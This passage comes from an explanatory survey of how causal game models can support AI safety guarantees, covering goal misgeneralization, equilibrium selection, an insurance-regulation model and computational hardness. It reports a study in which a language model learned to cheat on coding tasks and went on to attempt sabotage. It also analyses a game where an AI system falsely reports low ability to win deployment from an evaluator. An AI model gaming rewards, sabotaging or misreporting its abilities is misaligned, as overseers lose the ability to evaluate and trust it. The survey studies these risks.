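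| Leader plays T | What L costs the follower | How often he might play L | Leader gets from a perfect follower | Leader is sure of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of the time | 0.05 | always | 3.65 | 1.65 |
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | up to 12% | 3.50 | 3.26 |
| never | 2.00 | up to 3% | 3.00 | 2.94 |

Of the three commitments, the one that looks best against a perfect follower is the worst against this imperfect one. Causal games can represent such agents through a rationality relation that allows small errors, but someone has to measure the size of the errors, and they may grow in situations that training didn't cover.

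An agent also has to know enough about its environment to respond well when the environment changes. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* cites a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment to respond well to such changes. If the training data didn't contain enough causal information, a designer should expect the agent to respond badly to changes, even if it did well in training.

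### Goals that differ outside training

An agent may earn a high reward in training by pursuing a goal other than the one its designer intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game with a coin at the far end of every level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and often missed the coin. In training, collecting the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward, so nothing favoured the intended goal. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

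*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence from language models. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat and also began to do other harmful things, including attempting sabotage. Safety training on chat-style prompts corrected its behaviour in chats, but not in tasks where it acted through tools. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still cheated, but the other harmful behaviour didn't develop.

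For a causal game, this means that the agent may not act on the utility in the graph. The path test can show that MONA's objective gives an agent no reason to set up a later reward, but it can't show that the trained model has no such aim left over from earlier training. Carey's shutdown guarantee has a similar problem, because someone has to establish that the system will be obedient in situations it has never met.

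### Agents that believe they are in different games

An ordinary causal game assumes that every agent knows the game, knows that the others know it, and so on. Game theorists often relax this assumption but keep a common prior, which means that all agents start with the same probabilities for the situations they might be in and later disagree only because they receive different information.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* describes an evaluation in which even this weaker assumption fails. An AI system has high ability with probability 0.1 and low ability otherwise. It reports its ability to a human evaluator, who decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if she does and −1 if she doesn't. The evaluator gets 0 if she doesn't deploy it. She is testing for honesty, but the system believes that she is testing for dangerous abilities:

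| | The real game | The game the system believes in |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator sees | The system's ability and its report | Only the report |
| What she gets by deploying it | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if ability is low, −5 if it is high |

If the evaluator and the system both knew the real game, the evaluator would deploy only honest systems and the system would tell the truth. In the game the system believes it is playing, no strategy beats reporting low ability every time. An evaluator who heard "low" from every system would still deploy it, because her expected payoff would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. A system with high ability therefore reports low ability, but the real evaluator can see that the report is false and doesn't deploy it. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either game, so a designer who solved only one of them wouldn't predict it.

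No common prior could have produced these beliefs. The system is certain of the wrong game whichever game it is in, so a common prior would have to give the real game a probability of zero. If it did, the evaluator could not have become certain of the real game.

The paper's extension gives each agent its own model of the game, including what it thinks the others believe. Nash equilibria still exist if the game is finite and the agents remember everything they have seen and done, but the definition allows too many of them. The real evaluator assigns zero probability to the game the system imagines, so any policy for that game counts as a best response for her, even deciding at random. If the system expects her to decide at random, all reports are equally good for it, so both honesty and lying are consistent with equilibrium.

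To get a sharper prediction, the paper starts from the innermost belief and works outwards:

1. Suppose the system thinks that the evaluator expects honest reports. In the game it believes in, she would then deploy any system that reports low ability.
2. The system therefore always reports low ability.
3. The real evaluator knows this, so she compares the report with the system's true ability and deploys it only if they match.

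The prediction depends on what the system initially thinks the evaluator expects. If it thought that she expected random reports, it would conclude that she learns nothing from them, expects 0.4 from deploying and so deploys every system. It would then have no reason to lie. A designer using this method therefore needs evidence about what a system thinks its evaluators expect. Each agent must also give nonzero probability to everything it might observe, because otherwise the method can't be used to predict how the agent would respond to a surprise.

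### Agents that settle on different equilibria

A guarantee that holds in every equilibrium can still fail if the agents play different equilibria. Suppose every worker studies, as in one equilibrium, but the firm rejects graduates, as it may in another equilibrium where no worker studies. The worker then gets −3/2 on average, although every equilibrium gives her at least 7/2.

Agents with a long history together may have settled on one equilibrium, but newly deployed agents from different companies may not have. Making the desired action dominant, as Monderer and Tennenholtz do, removes this risk for agents that avoid dominated actions.

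Hammond and colleagues ran into the problem of several equilibria when they applied a causal game to data on British home insurance. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, had proposed to stop insurers charging existing customers more than new ones. In the model, two insurers set prices at the same time. A policy costs £206 to supply and is worth £296 to a customer. Switching insurers costs £38 for the 72% of customers who shop around, and the others never switch. One insurer starts with 60% of the customers.

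Hammond and colleagues find that before the ban, new customers pay £206 and existing ones pay £244. After it, the larger insurer charges everybody £288 and the smaller one charges £250, so the customer's average gain falls from £52 to about £23. The possible rates of switching are 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% and 72% before the ban, and 0% and 43.2% after it. Treating the rates in each list as equally likely, they conclude that the ban lowers switching by 14.4 percentage points. But switching would rise by 43.2 points if the rate were 0% before the ban and 43.2% after it.

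These prices also fail a check. Suppose the smaller insurer charges £250 and the larger £288, so that a customer of the larger insurer who shops around is indifferent between staying and switching.

- **If these customers stay**, the smaller insurer can attract them by charging £249. Its profit per customer in the market rises from 0.4 × £44 = £17.60 to 0.832 × £43 = £35.78.
- **If they leave**, the larger insurer can keep them by charging £287. Its profit rises from 0.168 × £82 = £13.78 to 0.6 × £81 = £48.60.

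One of the insurers therefore wants to change its price in either case, and also if only some of these customers leave. Hammond and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified, but a regulator would need to solve it again before relying even on its qualitative predictions.

### Games that are too hard to solve

Some games have no equilibrium. Fox studies agents that forget what they saw or did earlier, as a language-model agent might between sessions. Suppose such an agent makes a backup over two sessions and names server A or server B in each. If the two names differ, the backup fails and the agent loses 2 to an attacker. If they match, the attacker strikes one server, winning 1 from the agent if it is the server the agent named and losing 1 otherwise.

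If the attacker strikes one server more often, the agent does best to name the other in both sessions. If the attacker strikes both equally often, the agent does best to name the same server every time. Either way, the attacker then has a reason to change its strategy. Randomising separately in each session doesn't help the agent, because the names will sometimes differ. Fox's solution is a mixed policy, in which an agent draws its whole policy at random before it starts. Here, the operator could give both sessions the result of the same secret coin toss.

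*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that deciding whether a game with forgetful players has a Nash equilibrium is ∃ℝ-hard. This means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

Nobody knows a method that quickly finds an equilibrium in every two-player game, even when one is known to exist. A safety guarantee requires more than finding one equilibrium, because the designer has to rule out every bad one. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs above a given level. They also showed that the same question is easy for correlated equilibria, in which players follow a mediator's private advice.

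Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so any bound that holds for all correlated equilibria holds for all Nash equilibria too. Take the game of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver −9. Compared with swerving, a driver who dares gains 2 if the other swerves and loses 10 if he dares. She will follow advice to dare only if the other driver is at least five times as likely to swerve. Each outcome in which exactly one driver dares must therefore be at least five times as likely as a crash:

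Pr(crash) + 5 Pr(crash) + 5 Pr(crash) ≤ 1, so Pr(crash) ≤ 1/11

In the worst Nash equilibrium, the probability of a crash is only 1/36. The bound is loose, but a computer can find such bounds quickly if the payoff table is a manageable size. With 20 agents and two actions each, the table has more than a million cells.

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm for interventions is intractable in general. They cite *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) to show that such methods are practical when there are few agents, few actions and a graph of low treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. In a chain of 100 two-valued variables, where each depends only on the one before, calculating the last variable's probabilities takes 99 short steps. If each variable depended on all the earlier ones, the calculation could involve 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.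 Splitting a game into subgames can also help, and Fox reports that in the best case this finds an equilibrium exponentially faster than working from a game tree.

### Larger models and longer time spans

Mishra and colleagues used graphs in teaching examples. Liu and colleagues later applied similar graphs to trained agents, and Vonk and colleagues applied them to deterrence, but neither group tested a safety guarantee on a deployed system.

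Many real systems make the same kinds of decisions repeatedly. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* develops causal models of such systems that can be built from smaller parts and solved in stages. For example, a consumer might decide each year how much to spend. Only her savings carry over from one year to the next, so one can find her best choice in the last year for each amount she might have saved, then work backwards. With ten spending options a year for ten years, she has ten billion possible plans. If savings can take ten values, working backwards requires only about 1,000 comparisons.

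These models can also represent memory and attention as limited resources, so they don't require an agent to form perfectly rational beliefs. So far they cover only a single agent. Extending them to games will be harder because agents' policies can depend on one another in a cycle, as the worker's and the firm's do, which rules out solving for one policy before the other.

Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, derive a multi-step game from a causal model without giving the agents utilities. In their example, a detector signals that a car with a distracted driver is approaching an obstacle, and a driving assistant brakes. They prove that a group's actions caused an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided that all other agents act as the causal model prescribes. Without utilities, the game can't be used to predict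 what the agents will choose, but the designer also doesn't need to know what they want.
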